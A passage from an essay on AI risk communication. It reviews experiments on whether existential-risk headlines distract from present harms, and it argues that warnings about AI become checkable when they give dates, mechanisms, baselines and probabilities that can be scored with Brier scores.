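Another worry is that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a 2023 Nature editorial that called existential risk narratives "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's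 existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

| How people rated AI's present harms after reading existential headlines | First result | Result in Study 3 |
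| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact if they happened (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it did not reappear in the third study of 4,800 participants. In every group of that study, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

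This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can rate two dangers as serious without having to choose between them, while a safety team that hires a virologist can't spend the same salary on a fraud investigator. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result does not settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The headlines were also about threats to humanity's existence, and a warning about criminals with biological weapons might affect readers differently.

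*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the institutional version of the argument, including its premise that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, proponents of the argument would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms. These objections are fair, but they leave the argument unproven rather than refuted.

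A warning can also alarm people without getting them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. The study tested messages on 1,063 people. If this is right, advocates who lead with the worst case may lose an audience that a more ordinary example would have kept, even though they don't harm causes focused on more ordinary problems.

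### What makes it possible to judge a warning

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that such scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, only assessed for plausibility. That is largely true of a whole scenario told as a story, but many scenarios contain testable steps. In April 2025, a model that could break into well-protected systems without human help was still speculative. OpenAI's written definition of that capability made it possible to say 16 months later that such a model had arrived.

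Four features make this kind of check possible. A date fixes when to look. A mechanism, meaning the steps by which the harm would come about, lets people test those steps before the harm occurs. A baseline separates what AI added from what would have happened anyway. And a stated confidence lets people score the source over many warnings. The warnings in this set differ widely:

| Warning | Date | Mechanism | Baseline | Stated confidence |
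| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | About five years, for the technology | Cheaper skilled labour for attackers | Attacks as people then carried them out | None for single scenarios |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | None | Cheaper fake text | None at first | Unsure about its own decision |
| World Economic Forum, 2024 | Two years | False information disrupts elections | None | A rank, with no probability |
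| Siegel and colleagues, 2025 | 2023 and 2024 | AI use by criminal groups | None | Two decimal places and no margin of error |
| OpenAI on Astra, August 2026 | Immediate | A model attacks protected systems without human help | A threshold published in 2025 | "Cannot rule out" |

None of the five gives a probability. If they did, anyone could calculate a Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. For an event that never happened, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.64 and a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01. Over many forecasts, people who exaggerate dangers and people who play them down both get worse scores, whereas a tally of false alarms counts only against those who exaggerate.

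The warning "AI will transform cybercrime" is too vague to be scored as right or wrong. A forecast that could be scored might read: "There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 at least three national cybersecurity agencies will confirm attacks in which AI found a previously unknown flaw and criminals used it against more than 100 organisations." It would also give the number of such attacks that the same agencies confirmed in 2025, for comparison. If the deadline passed without such attacks, that alone would not discredit the author, who had given them only a 30 per cent chance. But if the same author had given 30 per cent to 20 such events and none had happened, readers would have good reason to stop trusting the author's forecasts.
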